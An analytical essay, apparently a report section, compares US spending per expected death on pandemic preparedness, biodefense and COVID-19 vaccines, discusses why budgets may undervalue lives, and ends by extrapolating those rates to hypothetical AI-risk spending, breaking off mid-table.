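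The risk of catastrophe may justify biodefense spending, but it doesn't explain how the money was spent. Anthrax and botulism account for 62 percent of BioShield's purchases, though neither can cause a pandemic. Someone mainly worried about engineered pandemics would put more into vaccine platforms, tests that can identify an unknown germ, and prevention, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that prevention received less than 2 percent of biodefense spending from 2001 to 2008. In 2017 the office that supports the international treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year.

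### What natural outbreaks got from the money

More than four-fifths of the spending that Sell and Watson count went to programs that could also help against natural disease. This money paid for hospital planning, state health departments and basic research on infections. BioShield gave $137 million to pandemic influenza, and its transfers kept BARDA running for several years. The Defense Department's research agency, whose biodefense work is part of the count, began funding Moderna's mRNA technology in 2013, seven years before COVID-19.

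In *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, Kirchhelle (2022) says that $1.1 billion of the 2002 money went to preparedness, surveillance and hospital capacity, but that laboratory spending rose only briefly. He argues that investment in a few specialist centers and selected threats helped governments justify cuts to the local laboratories that handle everyday disease. In early 2020 the United States struggled to test for a new virus, despite almost two decades of spending on detection.

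The programs with several purposes cost about $7.1 billion a year in 2025 prices. At a VSL of $10 million, they would have to save 710 lives a year to justify their cost, or 2.4 percent of the 30,000 natural pandemic deaths a year in the middle estimate. Preparedness plausibly prevents about twice that share, so these programs can be worth their cost even if no attack ever occurs. The programs aimed only at attacks cost $1.6 billion a year and would have to save 160 lives a year from attacks alone.

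## What governments paid for COVID-19 vaccines once people were dying

The US government spent more than $30 billion developing and buying COVID-19 vaccines, about 14 times what Congress gave the four countermeasure budget lines in 2019. The vaccines cost between about $9,000 and $480,000 per American life saved, depending mainly on which estimate of lives saved is right. Even the highest figure is far below the $2.1 million per life that peacetime preparedness costs in the middle case. Governments spent more in the crisis because each dollar bought much more, so their spending shows only the minimum they would have paid.

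### Operation Warp Speed

In spring 2020, HHS and the Department of Defense set up Operation Warp Speed to speed up the development, production and delivery of vaccines. The program worked with six companies, AstraZeneca, Janssen, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Vaccine makers normally wait for trial results before they build large factories, because most candidates fail and much of the investment is then lost. *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes how the government took on that risk so that large-scale production could start during the trials.

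Most of the contracts combined two kinds of payment. Push funding covers a company's costs whether or not its vaccine works, while pull funding pays only for a successful product. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for research and a contract worth up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, or $15 a dose, according to *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*. Pfizer paid for its own research, and the government agreed to buy its doses once the FDA authorized them. Pfizer therefore bore the risk of failure, while the government risked having to buy Pfizer's vaccine even if another turned out to be better or cheaper.

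The program backed two candidates from each of three technologies, so a flaw in one technology would not have ruined the whole program. Glennerster and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using different technologies with four candidates that each have a 29 percent chance of success, three of which use the same technology. The chance that at least one works is 63 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA candidate raises it to 66 percent, even though the mRNA candidate has only a 22 percent chance of success.

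GAO found in 2021 that companies also saved time by overlapping trial phases with each other and with animal studies. The FDA authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020. By then, according to TIME, the government had secured 900 million doses from the six companies, far more than Americans would need if every vaccine worked. By September 2021, it had acquired 673 million doses of the three authorized vaccines, enough for 373 million people.

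### The total bill

Published totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. GAO's *The Funding* counts about $13 billion in awards to the six companies by the end of 2020. *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) puts Warp Speed's spending at $18 billion. By the time of GAO's 2022 audit, the program had invested more than $30 billion, according to the news site Rappler.

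The US government spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines alone up to March 2022, according to a 2023 *BMJ* study by Hussain Lalani and colleagues. Of this, $29.2 billion bought doses, though the total is sometimes cited as if it had mostly paid for discovery and development. Only $337 million was spent before the pandemic.

These figures leave out most of the cost of giving the injections. Medicare paid about $40 per injection from March 2021, and Americans had received roughly 677 million doses by May 2023. At that rate, giving the injections cost up to $27 billion, so a high estimate of the total for the United States is about $60 billion.

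*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the vaccines cost the world $79.4 billion in 2020 and 2021. This includes $42.7 billion in advance purchase agreements, $13.2 billion in other public and nonprofit money, and $14.1 billion that companies invested. Delivery adds only $8.9 billion because the paper applies a cost from poorer countries, $3.70 per person vaccinated, to everyone, which is clearly too low for rich countries.

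### How many lives the vaccines saved

The best-known estimate of how many deaths the vaccines prevented comes from Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London. In 2022 they fitted a model of the virus's spread to the deaths in each country, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 8, 2020 and December 8, 2021 based on reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths.

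Benjamin and colleagues explain that the model holds everything else constant, including restrictions and people's behavior. That probably makes both totals too high. If no vaccine had arrived and many more people had been dying, the public would have stayed home more and governments would have closed more businesses. Part of the vaccines' benefit was letting people go out again without dying, but the model counts all of the benefit as lives saved.

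John Ioannidis and colleagues published a much lower estimate in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, calculating that vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths worldwide from 2020 to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 million to 4 million. They combined estimates of how many people in each age group caught the virus, how likely they were to die and how well vaccination protected them, rather than simulating the virus's spread. They also separated people vaccinated before their first infection from those who already had some immunity. This method counts few of the deaths that vaccines prevented by slowing outbreaks, and it depends on fatality rates, which Ioannidis has long estimated to be lower than many other researchers do.

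The two approaches differ even more on years of life saved. Ioannidis and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the people saved were 60 or older, and that vaccines saved 14.8 million years of life, or about six per person saved. Benjamin and colleagues, working from Watson's model, get 353 million years, or about 18 per person saved. This difference matters when agencies value years of life instead of lives.

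Dividing the $79.4 billion cost by the higher estimates of lives saved gives about $4,000 to $5,500 per life. The same cost can't be divided by the estimate of 2.5 million lives, because that estimate runs to 2024. But Ioannidis and colleagues also report one life saved for every 5,400 doses. The most expensive courses cost $60, or $30 a dose, so even if every dose in the world had cost that much, saving a life would have cost about $162,000.

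Meagan Fitzpatrick and colleagues simulated the American epidemic for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, and estimated that vaccines prevented 3.2 million deaths by November 2022. Their model includes the infections that vaccination prevented by reducing spread, and it is open to much the same objection as Watson's. Molly Steele and colleagues at the CDC estimated that vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths among vaccinated American adults by September 2021. The last row of the table applies the rate of one life saved per 5,400 doses to the 677 million American doses.

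| Estimate for the United States | Deaths prevented | Cost per life at $30 billion | Cost per life at $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 3.2 million | $9,400 | $19,000 |
| Steele and colleagues | 235,000 | $128,000 | $255,000 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues' world ratio | 125,000 | $240,000 | $480,000 |

The true price is probably lower than the figures in the last two rows, because Steele and colleagues cover only ten months and leave out people whom vaccines protected indirectly, while the $30 billion also paid for later doses. The world ratio is probably too pessimistic for a country where many old people got effective vaccines early. Converting these sums to 2025 prices would raise them by about a fifth.

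HHS values a life at $14.1 million, so even $60 billion is worth spending if it saves about 4,300 people. COVID-19 killed that many Americans in less than two days in January 2021.

### What a course was worth

Governments paid between $4 and $60 for a course of vaccine, usually two doses. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated what the courses were worth. They assumed that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling. They then calculated how much sooner the pandemic's harm would fall if factories could make more vaccine.

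On these assumptions, capacity to make 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. The more widely quoted figure of $6,200 comes from a version of their calculation in which all the capacity is ready at once, instead of half of it arriving three months later. Glennerster and colleagues compare the $6,200 with a price of under $60 and say the two differ by orders of magnitude.

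That comparison exaggerates the gap. The $60 buys one course, while the $6,200 is the value of the capacity to make one course every year, including the supply chains and clinics needed to deliver it. The $6,200 is also an average, and a government deciding whether to buy more needs the value of the next course. Castillo and colleagues estimate that capacity for another billion courses a year would have been worth $989 per course if ready in April 2021 and $576 if ready in July. The prices they found in vaccine deals ranged from $6 to $40, so even the lower estimate is at least 14 times what governments were paying.

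Vaccine companies couldn't raise prices as far as a shortage this severe would have pushed them in an ordinary market, because the public and politicians would not have tolerated it. A government that would have paid $1,000 for a course got it for $30 or $40. The price is therefore a very loose lower bound on what governments were willing to pay.

The contracts also put almost no price on speed. Athey and colleagues describe a company that sells a billion courses at $40 each. It earns $40 billion whether it delivers them in a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes 12 times the capacity. The European Union came closer to valuing speed when it sued AstraZeneca, which had delivered only a third of 300 million doses on time. The EU asked for €10 per dose for every day of delay, or about €600 a month for a two-dose course. That was far above any price in the vaccine contracts, though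 it was a claim for damages rather than an offer to pay. The judge limited the penalty to €10 per dose in total.

### The capacity governments did not buy

Before Warp Speed began, Athey and several colleagues advised the US government to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. The portfolio recommended in a later version of their model had 27 candidates and would have cost $170 per American, or about $56 billion, three times what Warp Speed spent. The expected benefit was $923 per American, from getting vaccines three months sooner.

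Other governments also bought less than the model recommended. The model implies that the world should have had capacity for 7.1 billion courses a year of the vaccines that succeeded, instead of about 3 billion, and that the difference would have been worth $1.7 trillion. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), an economist from the same team complains that governments spent trillions on fiscal support and perhaps $20 billion on vaccines. Castillo and colleagues put fiscal support at about $1.5 trillion a month worldwide, so the $79.4 billion vaccine bill equals less than two days of it. Much of that support moved money from taxpayers to households and firms without using up resources, but governments still had to finance it.

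The refusal to spend the full recommended sum is weak evidence of a limit on what governments would pay, because the last part of that sum would have achieved little. According to Athey and colleagues, half the recommended US budget would have produced 91 percent of the net benefit. That implies the first $85 per person would have returned roughly $770, and the second $85 about $153. A government that was slightly more pessimistic about vaccines, or that counted the economic cost of taxation, could reasonably have stopped halfway. Operation Warp Speed spent even less, about $55 per person.

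Officials may also have known more than the economists did. In the model, no candidate had better than a 29 percent chance of success, but four of Warp Speed's six won emergency authorization in the United States and a fifth won similar approval in Europe. With odds that high, 27 candidates would have been too many. Glennerster and colleagues mention that officials could manage only so many candidates and that only so many large trials could run at once. Companies were also short of capacity to fill and finish vials, and giving vaccines priority left less capacity for other life-saving medicines, according to GAO. Athey and colleagues add less defensible reasons, such as the fear of being seen to back failures or enrich drug companies.

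By early 2021 most of these excuses were weaker, since several vaccines had proved effective. The later model assumes that capacity costs about $10 for each course it can produce per year, so capacity for another billion courses a year would have cost about $10 billion. Even if shortages had raised that cost tenfold, the benefits would have been worth almost six times the cost. But most of the benefit would have gone to poorer countries, because rich countries were getting vaccines first. Castillo and colleagues estimate that the extra capacity would have brought widespread vaccination forward by four to five months worldwide, but by only one and a half to two months in rich countries. Governments that could afford the capacity may have valued their own citizens' lives highly and foreign lives much less.

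### The cost of staying home

Vaccines were a small part of what Americans gave up to avoid COVID-19. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, notes that the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP while facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. With his figure of $85,000 for GDP per person, the price is:

0.04 × $85,000 = $3,400 per person

$3,400 ÷ 0.003 = $1.1 million per expected death

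GDP per person was only about $64,000 in 2020, but converting that year's loss to current prices gives almost the same answer. The death rate affects the answer more. Jones also puts American deaths at 1.3 million, nearly 0.4 percent of the population, which would lower the price to about $0.9 million.

Each life saved cost $2.3 million if the economic sacrifice prevented half of the deaths that would otherwise have happened, and $11 million if it prevented a tenth. At HHS's value for a life, the sacrifice would break even if it prevented 8 percent of those deaths.

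Much of the lost GDP came from private caution, so not all of it reflects a public decision. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, whom Jones cites, used phone-location data to compare visits to businesses in neighboring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. If the lost GDP divides in the same way, government restrictions cost about $130,000 per expected death. This estimate is crude because the data cover only the first months and visits are an imperfect measure of output.

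Private caution is some evidence of willingness to pay, as wages in dangerous jobs are. But the people avoiding the virus often weren't the ones who bore the losses. A retired couple who stopped eating out saved money, while their waiter lost his job. Old people also faced a risk hundreds of times greater than young adults did, so a population-wide average describes hardly anyone's choice. Some output would have been lost even without private caution, because workers fell ill and foreign suppliers closed. But GDP leaves out much of what people gave up, including schooling and time with their families.

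The 4 percent loss also didn't result from anyone working out how much caution was worthwhile. Jones says there is little sense that it was optimal, and offers the comparison only as a suggestive benchmark.

In 2020, he and two other economists, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, had estimated how much consumption society should be willing to give up for one year to avoid all COVID-19 deaths. With a death rate of 0.44 percent, their answer was 28 percent. They assumed that the average victim would have lived another 14.5 years and valued each of those years at about six times a person's annual consumption. Multiplying the death rate by these two numbers gives 38 percent of a year's consumption. The answer drops to 28 percent after accounting for the fact that each additional dollar given up hurts more than the last.

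Jones now describes the result as 28 percent of GDP, which is $5.4 million per death at a GDP of $85,000 per person. The original paper measured it as a share of consumption, which is $3.6 million per death at his figure of $56,000 per person. Both are below HHS's $14.1 million, mainly because the victims were old and the sacrifice would have been large.

The 28 percent is the most that avoiding every death would be worth, and no one could have bought that result in 2020. The United States lost 4 percent, a seventh as much, and more than a million people still died. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Americans valued lives at a seventh of the proper amount. The estimate also starts from a value of life taken from other studies, so it isn't separate evidence of what people were willing to pay.

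### The crisis price and the peacetime price

Whether governments paid more per life in the crisis depends on which sacrifice we count:

| United States | Spending per expected death | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness, 2026 | $104,000 | $2.1 million if 5% of deaths are averted |
| COVID-19 vaccines | | $9,400 to $480,000 |
| All lost output | $1.1 million | $2.3 million if half of deaths were averted |
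| Output lost to legal restrictions | about $130,000 | unknown |

The economic loss per expected death was about 11 times the peacetime rate, but the part that governments imposed was close to that rate. Vaccines cost much less per life saved than preparedness. These comparisons are all imperfect because the circumstances differed in ways that affect the price.

In 2020 the threat was certain, whereas preparedness spending continues through years without a pandemic. Madhav and colleagues expect 33 to 50 years between pandemics as severe as COVID-19. Funding the four countermeasure lines for that long would cost $100 billion to $155 billion, three to five times the $30 billion spent on vaccines. Buying in a crisis avoids those years of spending, but vaccines bought in 2020 came too late for the roughly 300,000 Americans who died before the first vaccinations.

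Visible victims probably also made governments readier to spend. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people will pay far more to save a particular person than to lower everyone's risk a little. Ventilators fit this pattern best, because a patient who needs one is an identifiable person in a hospital. Vaccines fit it less well. News of deaths made the danger vivid, but nobody knows which vaccinated people would have died without the vaccine, just as nobody knows whom a stockpile might save.

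Economic recovery was the strongest reason to buy vaccines apart from saving lives. Castillo and colleagues calculate a benefit of $17.4 trillion, half of it GDP. Benjamin and colleagues leave out the gains from reopening but still find that vaccines prevented $564 billion in lost production and saved $222 billion in health care, about ten times what the vaccines cost. In the United States, a loss of 4 percent of GDP in 2020 was about $2.3 billion a day, so Warp Speed's $18 billion would pay for itself if it ended the loss eight days sooner. The economic gains alone were good reason to pay for the vaccines. The economic case for preparedness is weaker, because in the middle estimate the losses it avoids cover only about half the cost of the four lines.

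## Whether a budget shows what people are willing to pay

Low spending on pandemic preparedness is poor evidence that Americans place a low value on the lives at stake. Congress has refused requests that might have saved lives for about $2.3 million each, a sixth of the value HHS puts on a life. Voters may have wanted Congress to refuse, but elections also give politicians little reason to prepare, and the budget's path since COVID-19 fits this second explanation better. Declining to prevent a catastrophe can also be rational if prevention would cost too much on top of everything else, but that argument only works for far larger sums.

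### Voters may want other things more

A lawmaker with a fixed budget can put the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.1 million and still reject preparedness spending that would save a life for $2.3 million, because other programs may save lives for less. If better road barriers would save a life for $1 million, she should pay for those first.

She may also doubt that the additional spending would prevent enough deaths. The $2.3 million figure is based on the assumption that it would prevent 6 percent of expected deaths. If she expects it to prevent 1 percent, the price is about $14 million per life, and refusing is reasonable. She had some grounds for doubt in 2022, because the United States had come first in an international ranking of preparedness and then suffered more deaths per person than the world as a whole.

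Surveys suggest that the public also gives pandemics less weight than other disasters. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Pike, Shogren and colleagues (2020) asked 321 Americans in July 2013 to choose between policies that would save people from a pandemic, a terrorist attack or an environmental disaster. The choices involved only lives, so respondents did not have to put a dollar value on a tiny risk. The average respondent wanted nearly 1.5 people saved from a pandemic in exchange for giving up one saved from terrorism, and two in exchange for one saved from an environmental disaster. Using the $9.4 million that the Department of Transportation assigned to a traffic death, the researchers calculated a value of about $4.0 million for a life saved in a pandemic.

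The West African Ebola epidemic followed in 2014, and American news outlets reported heavily on how unprepared the United States was. When Pike and colleagues repeated the survey with 357 people in early 2015, the value had risen only to $4.4 million. The researchers had expected a larger change, because people usually give recent and vivid events too much weight.

Pike and colleagues believe that respondents considered pandemic deaths less likely than deaths from the other disasters, not less important. If so, the $4.4 million probably isn't what respondents thought a pandemic victim's life was worth. The pandemic in the survey also threatened several countries, while the other disasters threatened only the United States, so respondents who cared most about Americans would have valued preventing pandemic deaths less. The researchers think this had little effect.

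Even if we accept the $4.4 million figure, it is twice the $2.1 million per life that the existing budget costs in the middle case. It does make the refusals of President Biden's two later requests easier to defend, because the requests would have had to prevent another 3.2 percent of deaths to be worth the money, instead of 1 percent at HHS's value.

People give higher values when they are asked about money. In 2018 Sebastian Himmler and colleagues surveyed people in six European countries on what they would pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases and food-borne outbreaks. The average answer was a little over €20 a month per household, and the median was €10. When the team repeated the survey in spring 2020, the average had risen by about half. COVID-19 apparently changed people's answers, although Ebola, which killed two people in the United States, had not.

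The median of €10 a month comes to €120 a year, at least ten times what Germany's standby vaccine factories cost a household of two. But nobody in the survey had to pay, and someone who offers €10 a month for disease warnings might offer the same for flood defenses, cancer research and a dozen other causes, then find that the total was more than they were willing to pay. The answers are good evidence that people want some protection, but they only weakly indicate how much people would pay for it.

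### Elections reward relief more than prevention

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Most of the relief spending was direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. The preparedness spending paid for things like flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They accounted for each county's usual voting habits and for national swings between elections.

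The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. On average, spending on preparedness had no effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. More than $7 of that came within a single election cycle, so voters failed to reward even the benefits that arrived quickly.

The benefits of pandemic preparedness usually take longer to appear. Madhav and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has a 2 to 3 percent chance of occurring each year, so a president has an 8 to 11 percent chance of facing one in a four-year term. A president who prepares will probably leave office before the preparation has any visible benefit.

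Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters respond this way. A relief check goes to one household, while a levee protects a whole town, including people who would never vote for the president. TV stations cover rescues but not drills. Voters also can't see the damage a levee prevented. This last problem may be worse for pandemics, because if a detection network stopped an outbreak after 80 infections, many people would conclude the danger had been exaggerated.

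Politicians seem to understand the incentive. Healy and Malhotra cite research by Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel that attributes nearly half of federal disaster relief payments to political considerations rather than need. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports that the federal government spent about 30 times as much on disaster relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010.

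That imbalance is also a reason to be cautious about the voting result. Preparedness spending was so small that most voters had little to notice, and they might respond differently to a large program. Floods and storms also return to the same places, so voters there have more chance to learn from them than from pandemics.

Neglecting prevention may not be a failure of democracy. If voters care little about what happens in 20 years, a government that spends little on prevention is giving them what they want. Bechtel and Mannino found some support for this view when they asked each of 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for natural disasters and providing relief afterward. More patient people put more into preparedness. Neither having lived through a disaster nor expecting one made a consistent difference.

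But Bechtel and Mannino's experiments also show that people change their minds when they learn more. For one question, they described a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage from a flood that came once every ten years, and told different people that it would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support was higher when people were told that protection cost less or worked better, and the effect was about the same for supporters of different parties. Some opposition to prevention therefore comes from mistaken beliefs about what it costs and achieves, and a budget that reflects those beliefs is a poor guide to what informed voters would pay.

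### Alarm and neglect

Public health officials often describe pandemic funding as a cycle of panic and neglect. That description fits Congress's emergency votes for bird flu, H1N1, Ebola and Zika, and the state grants that shrank between them. Each emergency vote also made neglect less risky for politicians, because it gave them reason to expect money in the next emergency.

Public attention to COVID-19 faded quickly too. In January 2021, 78 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that dealing with the coronavirus should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The share fell to 60 percent a year later and to 26 percent by January 2023. Some of this decline was sensible, because vaccines and earlier infections had made the virus much less deadly. The risk of a different pandemic had not fallen, but Pew asked about COVID-19, so its polls don't show whether people still wanted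 to prepare for the next one. President Biden made his $88.2 billion request in March 2022, when much of the urgency had gone.

### When leaving a catastrophe unaverted is rational

A society might also have good reason to leave itself exposed to some catastrophes. The usual cost-benefit rule is to prevent every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this rule can fail when the sums are large, because paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves people poorer, which makes each further expense a greater sacrifice.

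In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption (what people have to live on). Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and at the future date. Consumption starts at 1, and well-being in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so it is always negative, and a total closer to zero is better.

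| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −1.54 − 3.08 = −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −2.37 − 2.37 = −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40 percent of their consumption to prevent either catastrophe. Prevention costs 35 percent, so each project passes its own cost-benefit test. Yet people are better off preventing only one, because once they have paid for it, they would give up at most a third of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than the 35 percent it costs.

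The second catastrophe also makes preventing the first more valuable. People would pay at most 40 percent to prevent the first, compared with 33 percent if it were the only one. They expect the second to make them poorer, so any further loss would hurt more.

When catastrophes differ in size, starting with the worst and working down the list can also be the wrong approach. Suppose preventing a large catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while preventing each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. A society that could prevent only one catastrophe should choose the large one, but a society that could prevent any number of them should prevent the two smaller ones and not the large one.

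None of this justifies a small pandemic budget. The problem arises in the example because prevention costs a third of everything people have, whereas the four countermeasure budget lines cost about 0.01 percent of GDP. Martin and Pindyck say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for projects that are small relative to the economy, as long as there are not too many of them.

We can use their model to calculate when society is already preventing too many catastrophes for another project to be worthwhile. With the same measure of well-being, a small project is worth doing if its benefit divided by its cost exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − w), where w is the share of consumption that people would give up to prevent all the catastrophes society is already preventing. Saving lives for $2.3 million each, when each is worth $14.1 million, gives a ratio of about 6, which would be too low only if w were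 above 83 percent. If people minded losses much more (a risk aversion of 4 instead of 2), w would still have to be above 45 percent.

In principle, many small projects can add up to such levels. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014), an earlier version of the paper, considers a long list of identical threats. Preventing each one costs 1.5 percent of consumption and is worth 2 percent. Society should prevent 17 of them, giving up 23 percent of its consumption, and then stop. But those projects are worth only slightly more than they cost, and a project that returns six times its cost would still be worth adding.

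Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real threats, using numbers they call speculative. They assume that a major pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting each year and kills 3.5 percent of the population on average, and that preventing pandemics would cost 2 percent of consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, society should prevent all of the threats except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With a risk aversion of 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but accept earthquakes, storms and bioterrorism. Society should prevent pandemics in every case they show.

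### What ending pandemics would be worth

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), a later paper by the same economists, puts the most that society would give up to eliminate pandemics at 10 percent or more of consumption every year, forever. For the United States in 2018, that was around $1 trillion a year. With a budget of 0.01 percent of GDP, the government seems to spend about a thousandth of what people would be willing to pay.

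The 10 percent comes from a model, not a survey. Martin and Pindyck assume that the value of a statistical life is seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, the middle of the published range. With a risk aversion of 3, this makes a death as bad as losing 73 percent of one's consumption. They also assume that a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills 4 percent of the population. If one came every 25 years, willingness to pay would be 18 percent. About two-fifths of the 10 percent depends on the risk of deep recessions, which raises the value of avoiding other losses.

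They acknowledge that the VSL works badly at this scale, because it comes from choices about small risks. Applied to every American, it gives a total of about $3,000 trillion, which no one could pay because it is nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. Even with a VSL of only two or three times lifetime consumption, people would give up 4 to 9 percent of their consumption to eliminate pandemics.

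The assumed death toll is a bigger problem for the comparison with the budget. A 2 percent yearly chance of losing 4 percent of the population means about 260,000 expected American deaths a year, almost nine times the middle estimate of 30,000. With 30,000 deaths, the formula lowers the willingness to pay to about 1.3 percent of consumption, or roughly $175 billion in 2018.

That figure is still the price of eliminating pandemics, which no existing program can do. If the four budget lines prevent 5 percent of deaths, their protection is worth about a twentieth as much, or $9 billion a year. Congress gave them $2.2 billion in 2019. Comparing the value of that protection with its cost gives a ratio of about four to one, which removes the thousandfold gap.

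Martin and Pindyck conclude that governments should spend far more on pandemics. The fourfold figure means that the existing budget is well below what the protection is worth, even if the death toll is much lower than the one they use. It doesn't prove their conclusion on its own, because it is an average and additional money may achieve less.

### What happened to spending after COVID-19

COVID-19 provides a test, because the three explanations lead to different predictions about the budgets that followed.

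| If low spending reflected | We would expect after COVID-19 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' preferences | A lasting increase, if people learned that the risk was greater than they had thought | A real increase of 14 percent between 2019 and 2026 |
| Political failure | Huge emergency spending and a smaller rise in the regular budget, which then fades | Over $30 billion for vaccines, and a regular budget that rose 19 percent by 2023 and has since fallen 4 percent |
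| Rational neglect | Full protection against some threats and none against others | Partial protection against many threats |

Rational neglect follows from a version of Martin and Pindyck's model in which reducing a risk further never gets harder. In that version, society should fully prevent some catastrophes and ignore the rest, with at most one partly prevented. The US government instead buys some protection against pandemics, anthrax, floods and earthquakes all at once. Partial protection against many threats can make sense if the first steps against each are the cheapest, which is a more realistic assumption. But under that assumption, rational neglect is no reason to refuse cheap steps against pandemics.

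Political failure fits the record best. Congress spent heavily once people were dying, and the regular budget stopped growing as attention moved on. The fit isn't perfect, because Congress kept most of the increase since 2019 and rejected the president's proposed cuts for 2026. Agencies, contractors and the need to replace stockpiles all help protect a program's existing funding.

Total federal spending on biodefense was still above $5 billion a year more than a decade after the anthrax letters, so funding can last after attention fades. Voters' preferences are also a poor explanation for the gap between spending on biological attacks and spending on natural outbreaks. In the survey by Pike and colleagues, people gave a life saved from terrorism about 1.5 times the weight of one saved from a pandemic. But if the risk of an attack is estimated from past ones, the government has spent at least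 35 times as much per expected death on biological attacks as on natural outbreaks.

Someone who thinks the budget reflects real preferences could reply that COVID-19 taught people that pandemics were more dangerous, and public health agencies less competent, than they had believed. If a lawmaker's estimate of expected deaths tripled while her estimate of the share that spending could prevent fell by two-thirds, the price per life would stay the same, and so might her vote. This is possible, and nobody recorded what lawmakers believed. But Operation Warp Speed succeeded quickly and the vaccines saved many lives, so it is hard to see why lawmakers would have become more pessimistic about vaccine programs in particular.

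### What we can infer from a budget

Congress votes on the four lines as part of a much larger spending law, and a member who supports the law may have no opinion about pandemics. The votes do show that the American political system has accepted roughly this level of protection for years, under presidents of both parties. This helps predict how much money a new program against a rare disaster is likely to get, and it allows comparisons between programs. Regardless of how much a life is worth, if the government spends far more per expected death on one threat than on another, someone should be able to explain why.

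The votes don't establish what a life is worth, because a lawmaker who voted for the 2026 budget could have been accepting a price from about $520,000 to $10.4 million per life, depending on the share of deaths they expected it to prevent.

A better test would be a vote on a single program, with a published estimate of how many lives it would save and evidence that lawmakers believed the estimate. The states' decisions on speed limits came closer to this. Congress has never held such a vote on pandemic preparedness.

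## What the pandemic rate would imply for spending on AI risk

Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. If the US government spent as much per expected death on that risk as it spends on pandemics, it would spend about $35 billion a year. If the chance were 0.01 percent, it would spend about $350 million a year, which is still probably more than it spends on AI safety now.

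The argument has three premises:

1. The US government spends about $104,000 for each expected pandemic death.
2. AI poses a certain number of expected deaths a year.
3. The government should spend as much per expected death on AI as on pandemics.

The implied AI budget is the rate multiplied by the expected deaths. With a population of 335 million and the risk spread evenly over the decade, the sum is:

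335 million × 1% ÷ 10 years = 335,000 expected deaths a year

335,000 × $104,000 = $35 billion a year

The $35 billion is 11 times the budget of the four countermeasure lines because 335,000 deaths a year is 11 times the 30,000 in the middle estimate for pandemics. At HHS's value of $14.1 million per life, the spending would break even by averting 0.7 percent of the 335,000 deaths, which means cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.993 percent.

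The rate depends on which programs we count and how many pandemic deaths we expect. The last two rows of the table use HHS's whole $6.7 billion countermeasure budget and the cruder range of 16,500 to 100,000 deaths.

| Pandemic rate used | Spending per expected death | AI budget at 1% over ten years | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines, 71,000 deaths | $44,000 | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion |
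| Four lines, 30,000 deaths | $104,000 | $35 billion | $3.5 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Four lines, 10,000 deaths | $311,000 | $104 billion | $10 billion | $1.0 billion |
| All HHS countermeasures, low | $67,000 | $22 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| All HHS countermeasures, high | $400,000 | $134 billion | $13 billion | $1.3 billion |

COVID-19 makes little difference here. At the 2019 rate of $91,000, the budget for a 1 percent risk would be $30 billion.

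### The biodefense and crisis rates

AI catastrophe is arguably more like a biological attack, or a pandemic that has already begun, than a future natural outbreak. The next table uses the spending rates for those two cases instead. The rate for a pandemic already under way is based on vaccines. It is their cost of $30 billion to $60 billion, divided by the 1.3 million American deaths that occurred plus those the vaccines prevented.

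| Rate used | Spending per expected death | AI budget at 1% over ten years | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense, judged by past attacks | at least $2 million | at least $670 billion | at least $6.7 billion |
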